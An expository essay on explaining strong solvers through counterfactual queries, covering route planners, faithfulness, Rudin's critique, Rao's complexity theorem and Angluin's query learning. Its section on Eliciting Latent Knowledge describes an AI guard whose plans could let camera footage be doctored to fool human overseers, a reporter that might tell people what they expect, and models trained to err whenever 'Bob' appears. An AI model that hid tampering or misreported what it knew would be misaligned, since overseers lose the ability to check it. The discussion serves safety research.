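# Whether a weaker explainer can explain a stronger solver by asking it counterfactual questions

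## What it means for a weaker explainer to question a stronger solver

Some computer programs find answers that the people using them could not have found. Chess engines, the best-known case, give a move and a score without reasons. A person or a second program can still change the problem slightly, run the first program again and compare the two answers. Researchers in explainable AI, which studies how to explain what automated systems do, disagree about whether an explanation built from such comparisons can accurately describe how the program works when its author could not have solved the problem.

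Route planning is a simple case. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from Seattle, where a planner sends a driver on the I-90 highway although the route over the Route 520 bridge is shorter. The driver asks, "Why not over the bridge?" To use invented numbers, the 520 route takes 20 minutes on empty roads, the I-90 route takes 26, and every other route takes at least 40. This morning, traffic adds 12 minutes on the 520 bridge, 2 on the roads leading to it and 2 on I-90. The planner therefore compares 34 minutes with 28 and picks I-90.

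The solver is the system whose answers need explaining, and the explainer is the person or system that produces the explanation. The explainer is "weaker" if it could not reliably find the solver's answers itself. The term applies to one task only. A language model that plays poor chess still writes far better prose than any chess engine. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) formalize this gap in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, where the solver is a planner. Given a problem and a required property such as lowest cost, the planner's algorithm arrives at the plan and the user's own reasoning does not. An explanation is the extra information that lets the user arrive at the plan too. Drivers need such information because, as Schild and colleagues point out, the best route can depend on a street fair 20 blocks away that never appears on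 the driver's screen.

### Three kinds of query

In a counterfactual query, the explainer asks the solver about an altered problem and compares the answer with the original one. The altered problem may be a perturbed input, meaning the original input with some part changed. For example, if the explainer sets the delay on the 520 bridge to zero and leaves the rest of the morning's traffic alone, the planner switches to the 520 route, which now takes 22 minutes. The original answer therefore depended on the bridge traffic. Schild and colleagues instead test whether the traffic on a chosen set of roads is enough by itself to produce the answer. They keep that traffic, reset all other roads to their empty-road times, and require that the recommended route still be the shortest. With only the bridge traffic kept, the 520 route takes 32 minutes and I-90 takes 26, so the bridge traffic was also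 enough by itself.

An ablation removes a part to see what changes. Cutting off the planner's traffic feed is an input ablation. The planner then goes back to the 520 route, which confirms that it was using the feed. A component ablation removes part of the solver's internals, such as a table of shortcuts the planner computed in advance. This requires access that an outside explainer usually lacks.

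The driver's own question calls for a contrastive case, a pair that answers "why this rather than that?" The explainer asks the planner for its best route over the 520 bridge, gets 34 minutes, and can tell the driver that the bridge would take six minutes longer. People mostly ask about plans in this form. In a user study reported in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), 89.9% of 168 questions were contrastive and concerned a particular choice. The contrast is often unspoken. In a passage reproduced in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), the psychologist Denis Hilton says that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". The explainer has to identify the right contrast because the answer depends on it. Traffic explains why the planner chose I-90 rather than the 520 bridge, but distance alone explains why it chose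 I-90 rather than the road around the lake. Under the definition in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), a full answer cites both the causes of what happened and the causes of the alternative that were absent.

The explainer can also use queries to look for a certificate, which is a set of input features that, when held fixed, guarantees the solver's answer whatever the other features are. The current travel times on I-90 and the 520 bridge together form a certificate, because traffic on any other road can only make the alternatives slower. The bridge traffic alone is not enough, since a crash on I-90 would change the route.

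### Three things an explanation can be about

"Because of the traffic on the 520 bridge" can mean three different things. It may explain why the answer is right. The I-90 route takes 28 minutes and the 520 route takes 34, which is a fact about the roads and would be true without the planner. It may instead describe how the planner's answers depend on the problem. If the other traffic stayed the same, the planner would switch to the 520 route once the bridge delay fell below six minutes. Or it may describe the steps the planner took to choose I-90.

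Route planners can take different steps and still give the same answers. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) describes Dijkstra's algorithm as working outward from the start, taking junctions in order of distance until it reaches the destination. A* search orders junctions by that distance plus a lower bound on the distance left, which steers the search towards the destination. Arc Flags works out in advance which regions of the map can be reached by a shortest path through each road segment, then skips segments that aren't on a shortest path to the destination's region. All three can return exact shortest routes. Except when routes tie, planners built on them then give the same route for any map and any traffic, so changing the roads or the traffic can't distinguish them by their routes. An account of how the answers depend on traffic is therefore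 true of all three planners if it is true of one, but an account of one planner's steps doesn't carry over to the others.

The reason an answer is right may not be the reason the solver gave it. Suppose a cruder planner always avoids the 520 bridge on weekdays before ten. This morning it returns I-90, which is fastest because of the bridge traffic. But it would return I-90 even if the bridge were clear. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts a definition from the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu that guards against this confusion by treating a sound argument for the right answer as independent of how a model came to its decision. An explanation can also be true of the solver when the answer is wrong. A planner with a broken sensor may detect a jam that is not there and wrongly return I-90. Nobody can explain why that answer is right, but "it reacted to the sensor" is a good account of what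 the answer depended on, and it is useful to whoever has to repair the system.

Research on automated planning has a similar division. Chakraborti and colleagues separate explanations of the algorithm's steps, of the problem description and of the plan itself. They find that most work leaves the algorithm out, because anyone with the problem description can check a plan's properties without knowing how the planner found it. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) gives the same reason. This reason is good when the solver is exact. If a planner always returns the fastest route, every fact about fastest routes is also a fact about what the planner would return, so the first two meanings of the driver's explanation coincide. A chess engine isn't guaranteed to return the best move, so an explainer that has found a good reason for a move still doesn't know whether the engine's choice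 depends on it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation has behavioural faithfulness when it correctly describes how the solver's answers would change if the problem changed. It has process faithfulness when it matches the steps by which the solver reached its answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the second property "explanatory faithfulness" and define it for neural networks as a close match, at each layer, between the intermediate values the explanation gives and those the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "faithfulness" alone to mean accuracy about the reasoning process. One assumption they find behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This would make the two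 kinds of faithfulness hard to separate, but it is false, because Dijkstra's algorithm and A* can return the same shortest paths while searching differently.

Behavioural faithfulness comes in degrees, and inputs and outputs are enough to measure it. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) propose a measure called sufficiency in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. If "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one photograph as savannah, other photographs with zebras should get the same label, and the share that do is the score. For the driver's explanation, one would collect mornings with heavy traffic on the 520 bridge and count how often the planner chose I-90. The score depends on which mornings are included; a few with I-90 closed would lower it. So a figure for behavioural faithfulness means little without the range of problems it covers.

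Behavioural faithfulness also does not single out one explanation. Schild and colleagues construct a small network in which a direct road takes 100 minutes and a detour has two legs. The first leg can use any of several parallel roads, which all lead into a single road for the second. Each leg takes 49 minutes when empty and 51 in traffic. Traffic on all the parallel roads would explain why the planner takes the direct road, and so would traffic on the shared road alone. Both explanations are behaviourally faithful, but Schild and colleagues prefer the second because it is smaller and therefore easier for a person to understand, a reason that depends on people rather than on the planner.

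Process faithfulness is harder to test. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) says this is because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions. This needs some qualification because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, researchers who have a network's weights can read every number in it and rerun any input exactly. They lack a description at the right level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow three levels from the neuroscientist David Marr: the goal of a computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation. Process faithfulness concerns the algorithm, and researchers can know all the underlying arithmetic without knowing the algorithm.

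Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and it differs from both kinds of faithfulness. Many drivers would accept "I-90 has fewer traffic lights" even if the planner had no data on traffic lights. Asking people to judge faithfulness does not help much because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model without it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, but the highlights would still be a false account of the model. The problem is worse when the explainer is weaker than the solver, because the explainer cannot spot a wrong reason by already knowing the right one.

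### Solving and questioning

Solving ability is the skill of finding the answer, while questioning ability is the separate skill of choosing informative queries and drawing the right conclusion from them. Suppose that on another morning the 520 bridge has its 12-minute delay and a closed ramp adds 15 minutes more. Removing only one of these delays doesn't change the solver's route, because the other still keeps the 520 route slower than I-90. A careless explainer would conclude that neither delay matters, but a better one would also try removing both together and see the route change. An explainer can do this without being able to plan a route across Seattle.

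*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) measured language models' ability to solve problems separately from their ability to ask for missing information. Each problem lacked exactly one fact, and the model had to pick, from a list, the question that would supply it. The best models chose correctly in about 50% of logic puzzles and 47% of block-stacking puzzles, compared with more than 90% in school arithmetic. Li and colleagues then kept only the problems that a model could solve in at least one version with the missing fact filled in. Accuracy at choosing the question hardly changed on the logic puzzles, but these have true-or-false answers, so models may have solved some by guessing. On the block-stacking puzzles, which do not have that weakness, the best model still reached only 54%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the percentages are surely out of date, but they show that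 some models could solve a problem without being able to tell what to ask about it. A weaker explainer would need to ask good questions about problems it cannot solve. *QuestBench* does not establish whether any model can do this, and Li and colleagues suspect that asking well requires some reasoning ability.

The explainer needs concepts to state what the answers to its queries have in common. Without them, even well-chosen queries yield only a list of altered problems and answers. The driver's case is easy because roads have names, but chess is harder. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, work with "motifs", properties that a position either has or lacks. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" neatly separates the positions that follow a good move from those that follow a worse one. But it also holds in a very similar position where the advantage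 has gone, so the pattern was a coincidence of the sample. The solver's own terms may not help either. Many planners choose actions by estimating the distance to the goal in a simplified version of the problem, and Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, consider even that vocabulary unsuitable for explaining a plan to a person.

### The two positions and the evidence

On one view, querying the solver is enough to explain it. Press and Golubev explain why an engine prefers one move to another and test their explanations on positions that the explainer has not seen. They say that they do not measure whether these explanations "reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". Fox and colleagues go further and argue that an explanation does not, in general, require retelling the algorithm's steps.

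The opposing view is that a faithful explanation must reproduce the solver's reasoning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider matching outputs sufficient if the algorithm behind them differs. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) make a related demand about the explainer's strength, calling playing ability "an important prerequisite for useful explanations". The two demands are often made together, but they are distinct. A strong player may explain an engine's move with reasoning the engine never used, and a weak player with access to the engine's internals may trace some of its steps correctly.

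Philosophical argument can settle which kind of faithfulness a purpose calls for, but not how often explanations built from queries achieve it. Theorems can establish how many queries a class of functions requires, or prove that no practical number is enough, but they hold only for that class, and a chess engine may fall outside it. Experiments with hidden rules give the cleanest measure of questioning ability because the correct answer is known. However, somebody had to be able to write the rule down, so the rules are probably simpler than whatever makes a solver superhuman. With chess and Go engines, the gap in strength is real, but a researcher can only check whether an explanation predicts the engine's preferences in new positions, not look up the reason for them.

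Working systems that explain schedules or plans show whether people get usable answers from rerunning a solver on an altered problem. Their problems are usually stated in terms the user already knows, which removes much of the difficulty of unfamiliar concepts. Stress tests can prove that a weaker party has learned where a stronger one fails, but still leave the stronger party's ordinary good answers unexplained. The most direct evidence on the opposing view would come from comparing outside explainers with ones that share the solver's internals or match its strength. This comparison is informative only if it changes one of these at a time, because if an explainer gains both access and skill and then does better, either could be the cause.

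## Arguments that a faithful explanation must reproduce the solver's reasoning

Much of the case against explaining a solver from outside begins with an objection to imitation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, criticized a common practice in which researchers train a second, simpler model to imitate an opaque one and then present the simple model as the explanation. She calls a model a "black box" if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. For the complicated kind, her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

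1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that reproduces most of its behaviour.
2. If the explanation matched the black box perfectly, it would equal the black box, and people could use the explanation instead.
3. The black box would then have been understandable all along, which it is not.
4. Therefore the explanation must be wrong about the black box somewhere.

Rudin also argues that an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Users who cannot tell when it is wrong cannot rely on the explanation, and therefore cannot rely on the black box either.

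Two programs that give the same output for every input are "equal" in the second premise's sense, but they need not take the same steps, as Dijkstra's algorithm and A* show. The argument therefore concerns behavioural faithfulness and gives no reason to demand that an explanation reproduce the solver's reasoning. The first premise further limits the conclusion to explanations meant to stand in for the solver. "With the other traffic unchanged, the planner would switch to the 520 route if the bridge delay fell below six minutes" could not replace a route planner, because it is no help with any other trip, but it can still be exactly true. Rudin's argument rules out an explanation that is complete, perfect and simpler than the solver, but it does not rule out true partial explanations.

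The untrustworthy 10% is also less of a worry when people can still query the solver. A driver who doubts the six-minute threshold can rerun the planner with a five-minute delay and settle that case with one query. Cases that nobody checks remain unsettled, so Rudin's warning still applies to any explanation that people present as a general rule with unknown exceptions.

Her remedy is to build models that people can understand in the first place. She compares COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, with a three-rule model based on age and past crimes. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and is no more accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) repeats her proposal that nobody should use a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without first proving that no interpretable model comes close to its accuracy.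 This is good advice where simple models do as well. But nobody has found a short list of rules that plays chess as well as an engine, so people who want engine-strength moves still need a way to explain them.

### Imitating the outputs for the wrong reason

Rudin considers the missing 10% less important than another problem, which is that an explanation can match a model's predictions without being faithful to what the model computes. For example, journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to COMPAS scores. Because their model depended on race, they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history without using race. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation could predict the scores fairly well from race even if COMPAS ignored it.

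The race-based account would also fail a behavioural test, so this example is not specifically an argument for process faithfulness. If COMPAS works as Rudin thinks it may, changing only the race in a defendant's file, with age and criminal history fixed, would change the score the journalists' linear model predicts but not the score COMPAS returns. The journalists' model fitted the people in the data but would have been wrong about altered versions of them. The example therefore counts against inferring a solver's reasons from correlations in its past answers. Counterfactual queries are a good way to avoid that error, and they require only permission to run the solver, not access to its internals.

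### How much a simpler account must get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a mathematical relative of Rudin's claim. Let f be the solver and g the explanation, both treated as functions from inputs to outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Rao's "Complexity Gap Theorem" is that if

K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the reference computer, then there is at least one input x for which f(x) ≠ g(x). The proof takes a few lines. If g agreed with f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f. K(f) could then be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

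The theorem guarantees at least one failure, but it does not establish how many there are or on which inputs they occur. Suppose a route planner covers a city with 100,000 junctions, and therefore about ten billion possible trips. It returns the fastest route except on a thousand trips, picked at random, for which it has a stored detour. The list of exceptions adds more than 20,000 bits to the shortest program for this planner. The explanation "it returns the fastest route" is therefore much simpler than the planner and must fail somewhere, but it fails on only one trip in ten million. Another simple explanation, such as "it always takes the highway", might fail on most trips, and the theorem applies equally to both.

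Rao concludes that no regulation can ensure unrestricted AI capabilities, understandable explanations and negligible error all at once. Whether an error is negligible depends on how one measures it. For the planner with the stored detours, the worst-case error is the maximum possible, but the average error is almost zero.

Rao does argue that failures must be common for one class of functions. A function of n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible inputs, so a table of its yes-or-no answers takes 2ⁿ bits. If coin flips filled in the table, Rao's proof shows that almost certainly every explanation up to about 18% of the table's length is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims the same for every explanation even slightly shorter than the table, but an explanation that copies nine-tenths of the table and answers "no" to everything else is wrong on only about 5% of inputs. But a solver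 that copes with new problems is very different from a random table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks generalize to the extent that they pick up regularities in their training data, and regularities make a short description possible.

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which matters a great deal for solvers that search. A program for perfect chess needs only the rules and an instruction to follow every line of play to the end of the game and choose the move with the best guaranteed result, so it would fit on a few pages. Perfect chess is therefore simple by Rao's measure, and the theorem allows a short explanation with no errors. Nobody could use that explanation, because no computer could finish the calculation. Rao treats program length as a stand-in for the mental effort of understanding a function, but the effort in chess comes from the number of positions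 to consider, which program length does not measure.

Rao's other results favour partial explanations. For a given limit on complexity, the best explanation of the solver's behaviour near one input never has a larger maximum error than the best explanation for all inputs, because the general explanation could also be used near that input. Its maximum error can be much smaller. For example, one more minute of delay on one road lengthens the fastest trip by at most a minute. If the morning's delays differ from today's by no more than two minutes in total, "the trip takes 28 minutes" is right to within two minutes. An explanation that covered every possible morning this way would divide the possible delays into a grid and state a time for each cell. With ten roads, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of cells by 1,024.

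Rao claims that local explanations also stay short in much larger neighbourhoods, but the proof does not count the bits needed to store a different value for each part of the neighbourhood. The planner's choice of route also changes less smoothly than the travel time. It flips when the bridge delay passes six minutes, so an explanation of the choice has to include that threshold.

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, cites Rao's theorem and goes further, arguing that a full explanation of a language model would be a complete set of readable rules for its behaviour. Such a set would amount to an expert system, the kind of hand-written rule program that engineers built in the 1980s. Because expert systems turned out to be weaker than language models, Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models must be those that rules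 cannot capture. This argument confuses the rules that people managed to write with all the rules that could exist. The engineers of the 1980s got their rules by interviewing human experts and had no language model to question. Cheng also accepts that local and approximate findings about a model's internals have scientific and safety value, so this argument, too, applies only to complete explanations.

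### Different programs with the same outputs

The best argument for the opposing view is that input queries alone cannot establish that an explanation has process faithfulness, whether or not the explanation is simple. A program that sorts lists of numbers might use insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and slots each into place among those already sorted. Or it might use merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. Like the exact route planners, the two methods always give the same answers by different steps, so an explainer that sees only inputs and outputs has no evidence for one over the other, however many lists it tries.

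This argument is valid, and it also applies to partial explanations. The sorted list does not support even a small, local claim about process, such as "On this list, the program began by comparing the 7 with the 3." The argument does not count against behavioural faithfulness, since both programs return the numbers in ascending order. It also differs from the problem of having asked too few questions. If two programs agreed on every list an explainer had tried but disagreed on longer ones, more queries would eventually separate them, although the number needed might be impractical.

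A defender of questioning can reply that real solvers produce evidence beyond their final answers. Insertion sort needs about 1,000 comparisons for a list of 1,000 numbers already in order, and nearly 500,000 if the list is in reverse. Merge sort needs roughly 5,000 to 9,000 whatever the order, so someone could tell the two apart by timing them on well-chosen lists. Many chess engines also report the lines they are considering as they search. This evidence rules out some accounts of the process but rarely leaves just one. For example, many other sorting methods have timings like those of merge sort.

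Component ablations can do more if the explainer is allowed to edit the program. For example, if it replaces merge sort's merging step with one that joins the two halves end to end, the program returns the list in its original order. Insertion sort has no merging step to replace. An ablation is informative when rival accounts predict different results from removing the same part. It can mislead when another part then performs the same function, much as removing one of two delays on the 520 route changed nothing.

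Even with complete access to a solver, several explanations of how it works may fit the evidence. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every way of deleting neurons and connections, and they found 85 remaining "circuits" that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, they could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways, all consistent with the neurons' activity.

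They also did the reverse, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the neurons, and checked whether the two outputs still agreed. They tried two algorithms for XOR and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Some of these only placed the same algorithm in different neurons, which would not matter to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. But both algorithms passed, even though the test used the network's internals, so they could not determine from the test which one the network was using.

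A network that computes XOR is far smaller than a chess engine, and the evidence on how size affects the number of explanations that fit is mixed. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. But fewer explanations fitted when they trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four. They had expected this, reasoning that a network computing more functions has less spare capacity. A strong solver is large and also computes many functions, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

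Ayonrinde and Jaburi maintain that each network has a unique underlying explanation, which a faithful account should match. Their disagreement with Méloux and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a network carries out only one series of arithmetic operations, but those operations have many simplified descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a match at every layer, whereas an explanation can leave out much of the network and still pass the tests that Méloux and colleagues examined. A stricter test, such as one requiring a causal reason for everything left out, might eliminate many of the rival explanations. Until someone has such a test, an explainer with full access to the network can reject more accounts than an outsider can but may still be unable to tell which of the remaining ones is the solver's reasoning.

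Méloux and colleagues also consider a less strict answer, that several incompatible accounts are acceptable if all of them let people predict and control the system. Anyone who takes this position about internal accounts has little reason to reject a behavioural account that predicts just as well, although a behavioural account cannot offer control over the solver's parts.

### Knowledge that does not reach the output

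In sorting and route planning, the output contains what the user wants to know. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where it does not. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences protect the diamond. Others let a thief take it and make the camera show a diamond anyway. The forecast videos look alike, so people cannot tell a safe sequence from a disastrous one. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter" that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The reporter would share the computation that the predictor uses to work out what is happening.

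The case for following the solver's inferences can be put like this:

1. The predicted video can be the same whether the diamond is safe or gone.
2. The predictor's internal computation distinguishes the two, because it could not forecast the doctored video without taking the tampering into account.
3. Working out which has happened may require inferences that the explainer cannot make.
4. Therefore an explainer that answers reliably must draw on the predictor's own inferences.

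Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables such as "is the diamond in the room?" with arrows that mark which variables depend on which. Given a plan and the first part of the video, the predictor computes the probability of each value of the remaining variables. This can be very hard even for someone who has the whole diagram, because it requires finding the best explanation of the observations. An honest reporter would skip that work and read the relevant variables after the predictor had finished.

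Training such a reporter is difficult because people can only grade answers that they know. A reporter that gives the answers a person would give after watching the video does well on all the easy cases but misses any tampering that people cannot see. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* also points out that if the predictor is very large and uses concepts unlike human ones, translating its conclusions may be harder than working out the answers from scratch. Training could then produce a reporter that works out its own answers, which might often be right but would not report what the predictor had concluded. A more capable reporter can do this more easily, so skill at the task does not guarantee faithfulness.

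The conclusion is too weak to support the opposing view. Drawing on the predictor's inferences means using their results, and a reporter can do that without describing the steps to anyone. Christiano and colleagues say that if the answer is ever "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering happened or anything else about the AI's mental state. They want one true statement about something the predictor has worked out. This counts as process faithfulness because the statement concerns an internal result, but it is only partial and local.

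An explainer could try to get the same statement through counterfactual queries, by deleting one action from the plan and asking for a new forecast. Suppose the video now shows an empty pedestal. The deleted action might have doctored the camera or locked the door against the thief, and removing either would produce the same video. The explainer could then add an action that ought to be visible, such as switching off the lights, and check whether the forecast video goes dark. This would expose crude tampering, but not tampering good enough to fake the darkness too. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case and reject a method if they can find a single plausible situation in which it fails. By that standard, questioning the predictor from outside is not enough. Their argument does not address how often it would fail in practice.

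"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not claim to have a training method that yields an honest reporter. It uses the Bayes net as a simplification and suggests that the basic idea carries over to many other ways of reasoning, though this is less obvious for a predictor that does not reason with probabilities. Its outlook in 2021 was optimistic. It described many unexplored approaches and predicted real progress by the end of 2022, at least in understanding why the problem is difficult, if not in solving it.

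Later experimental work suggests that the translation is sometimes easy. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* used language models trained to make systematic errors whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave a wrong one. The probe followed none of the model's reasoning. An outsider could also have got the right answer here by deleting "Bob" and asking again, if it had thought to try that. The vault has no such word to delete, and nobody can check the answers to some questions about it.

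### Explaining by showing what would have been different

Some philosophers do not regard a partial explanation as inferior. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward argues that explaining an outcome means showing what it depends on, so that one can say what would have happened if things had been different. The dependence must hold under intervention, which means changing one factor in a way that affects the outcome only through that factor, but it need not hold in all circumstances. For example, the law that a spring stretches in proportion to the weight hanging from it explains how far the spring stretches under an ordinary load, even though the law is false for heavy loads and leaves out the atoms in the metal.

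By Woodward's standard, the six-minute threshold explains the planner's choice of I-90 because it lets the driver work out what the planner would do with a delay of three minutes or ten. If COMPAS ignores race, the race-based account of it fails this standard, however well it fits past scores, because changing a defendant's race would not change the score. Rudin was therefore right to criticize explanations like the race-based account, but her argument does not apply to ones like the threshold.

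Counterfactual questions can also be about a solver's internals. Answering "What would the program return if its merging step only joined the two halves?" requires an account of how the program works inside. An engineer who plans to modify or repair a solver needs answers of this kind, but a driver deciding whether to trust this morning's route does not. It is therefore reasonable for people who want to change the solver to demand that an explanation reproduce its reasoning, but there is no reason to extend that demand to everyone else.

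A contrastive explanation must show why the solver chose one answer rather than another, which some true explanations fail to do. Rudin gives the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a classifier relied on. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical. Both may accurately show which parts of the image mattered, but neither can explain why the classifier chose the husky rather than the flute. A partial explanation may omit almost everything about the solver, but it has to include whatever made the difference between the chosen answer and the rejected one.

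Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, responds to Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong. Sullivan points out that scientists have never insisted on strict truth and routinely put deliberate distortions, called idealizations, into their theories. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points with no size. It works well for air at everyday pressures, and the false assumption helps people see how pressure, volume and temperature are related.

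This defence does not cover every false explanation, and Sullivan's full title distinguishes idealization from deception. The route planners illustrate one way to make this distinction. Suppose a planner treats routes as tied when they differ by less than ten seconds. "It picks the fastest route" is then slightly false but harmless, since the omitted detail could matter only in a near tie. For the cruder planner that avoids the 520 bridge on every weekday before ten, the same sentence omits the one rule that determined this morning's answer.

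A weaker explainer has trouble telling which of these planners it has. A physicist can use what is known about molecules to work out when the gas law will begin to fail, but an explainer that has only the solver's answers must look for the limits of its account by changing the problem. Both planners return I-90 on a weekday morning with heavy traffic on the bridge. To see the difference, the explainer has to think of asking what the planner would return on the same morning if the bridge were clear.

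## What can be proved about explaining a function by querying it

For some kinds of function, it is possible to calculate how many queries an explainer needs. Suppose a solver takes 20 features, each either on or off, and returns "yes" or "no" by the rule

f = (x1 and x2) or (x3 and x4 and x5).

The other 15 features have no effect. All 20 are on, and the solver has returned "yes". The explainer can run the solver on any setting of the features but has never seen the rule.

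Switching off any one of the 20 features leaves the answer unchanged, so these input ablations don't reveal which features produce it. If x1 is off, x3, x4 and x5 still produce a "yes", and if x3 is off, x1 and x2 still do. Philosophers call this overdetermination: more than one sufficient cause is present, as with the two delays on the 520 route.

The computer scientist Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, uses a better procedure, which she adapted from Leslie Valiant. The explainer switches features off in order and leaves each one off unless its loss changes the answer:

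| Feature switched off | Features still on | Answer | What the explainer does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | x2 to x20 | yes | leaves x1 off |
| x2 | x3 to x20 | yes | leaves x2 off |
| x3 | x4 to x20 | no | restores x3 |
| x4 | x3, x5 to x20 | no | restores x4 |
| x5 | x3, x4, x6 to x20 | no | restores x5 |
| x6 to x20, in turn | x3, x4, x5 and those not yet tried | yes each time | leaves them off |

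After 20 queries, only x3, x4 and x5 are on. These three features form a certificate because f is monotone, meaning switching a feature on never turns a "yes" into a "no". The solver returns "yes" with the other 17 features off, so it must also return "yes" for all 131,072 of their settings, nearly all of which the explainer never tried.

The explainer has learned this without determining whether the solver checks x1 and x2 first, starts with x3, x4 and x5, or looks up the answer in a table of 1,048,576 entries.

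However, the explainer has missed a smaller certificate, {x1, x2}, which it would have found by working backwards from x20. The procedure guarantees only that the certificate contains no unnecessary features. If the rule were "x1, or all of x2 to x20", working forwards would leave 19 features, although x1 alone is enough. The explanation "because x3, x4 and x5 are on" is true, but it could mislead someone who wants to change the answer, since switching off all three doesn't change it while x1 and x2 stay on.

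The explainer can find the smaller certificate by switching off x3, confirming that the answer is still "yes", and trimming the remaining 19 features as before. This takes 20 more queries and leaves x1 and x2. Any third certificate without superfluous features must omit at least one feature from each of the two known ones, so the answer would stay "yes" with those two features off and everything else on. There are six pairs with one feature from each known certificate, and the second run already tested two of them. Four more queries show that the other pairs also produce a "no", which rules out a third certificate. So 44 queries in total determine f on all 1,048,576 inputs.

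This works only if f is monotone, which the explainer cannot establish from the 44 answers. Suppose the solver made one exception and returned "no" when x3, x4, x5 and x17 were on and everything else was off. None of the 44 queries uses that setting, so the explainer would get the same answers and reach a false conclusion. It needs some other reason to assume monotonicity. The driver has one, because a delay on a road that isn't part of the I-90 route can never make I-90 a worse choice. There is no such reason in chess, where an extra pawn usually helps its owner but can also block the owner's rook.

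### Learning the whole function

Angluin proves that a version of this method works for every monotone function. If the function has m minimal certificates for "yes" and n features, the explainer needs at most m × n membership queries and m + 1 equivalence queries. In a membership query, the explainer asks for the answer to one input. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete account of the function and either learns that the account is correct or receives a counterexample, an input on which the account is wrong. For the 20-feature rule, the limits are 40 membership queries and three equivalence queries.

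Anyone who can run the solver can get answers to membership queries. Equivalence queries are harder because a chess engine, for example, takes positions as input and can't check a theory about chess engines. In the 20-feature example, checking six pairs replaced the last equivalence query, but this kind of check can take far too many queries. In the 40-feature version of a case Angluin constructs, the features form 20 pairs, and the answer is "yes" if both members of any pair are on. The answer is also "yes" if every feature in one additional certificate is on. This certificate contains one member of each pair, so there are 1,048,576 possibilities, and an explainer that can only run the solver may need 1,048,575 queries to identify the right one.

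Certifying any single "yes" from this solver still takes at most 40 queries. The simpler account, "yes if both members of some pair are on", is wrong on one input in about a trillion. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem guarantees that an account simpler than the solver is wrong on some input, and Angluin's example shows how many queries it can take to find one.

Angluin's best-known result concerns finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between a fixed set of states, and returns "yes" or "no" according to the state in which it ends. Her algorithm groups beginnings of strings that seem to lead to the same state, and separates two beginnings when it finds an ending that gives different answers after them. Take an automaton that returns "yes" if a string contains an even number of 1s. The beginnings "1" and "11" lead to different states because the automaton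 returns "no" for "1" and "yes" for "11". The beginning "11" and the empty string lead to the same state because they give the same answer whatever follows. The algorithm builds an automaton from these groups and proposes it in an equivalence query. A counterexample shows that it has to split some group.

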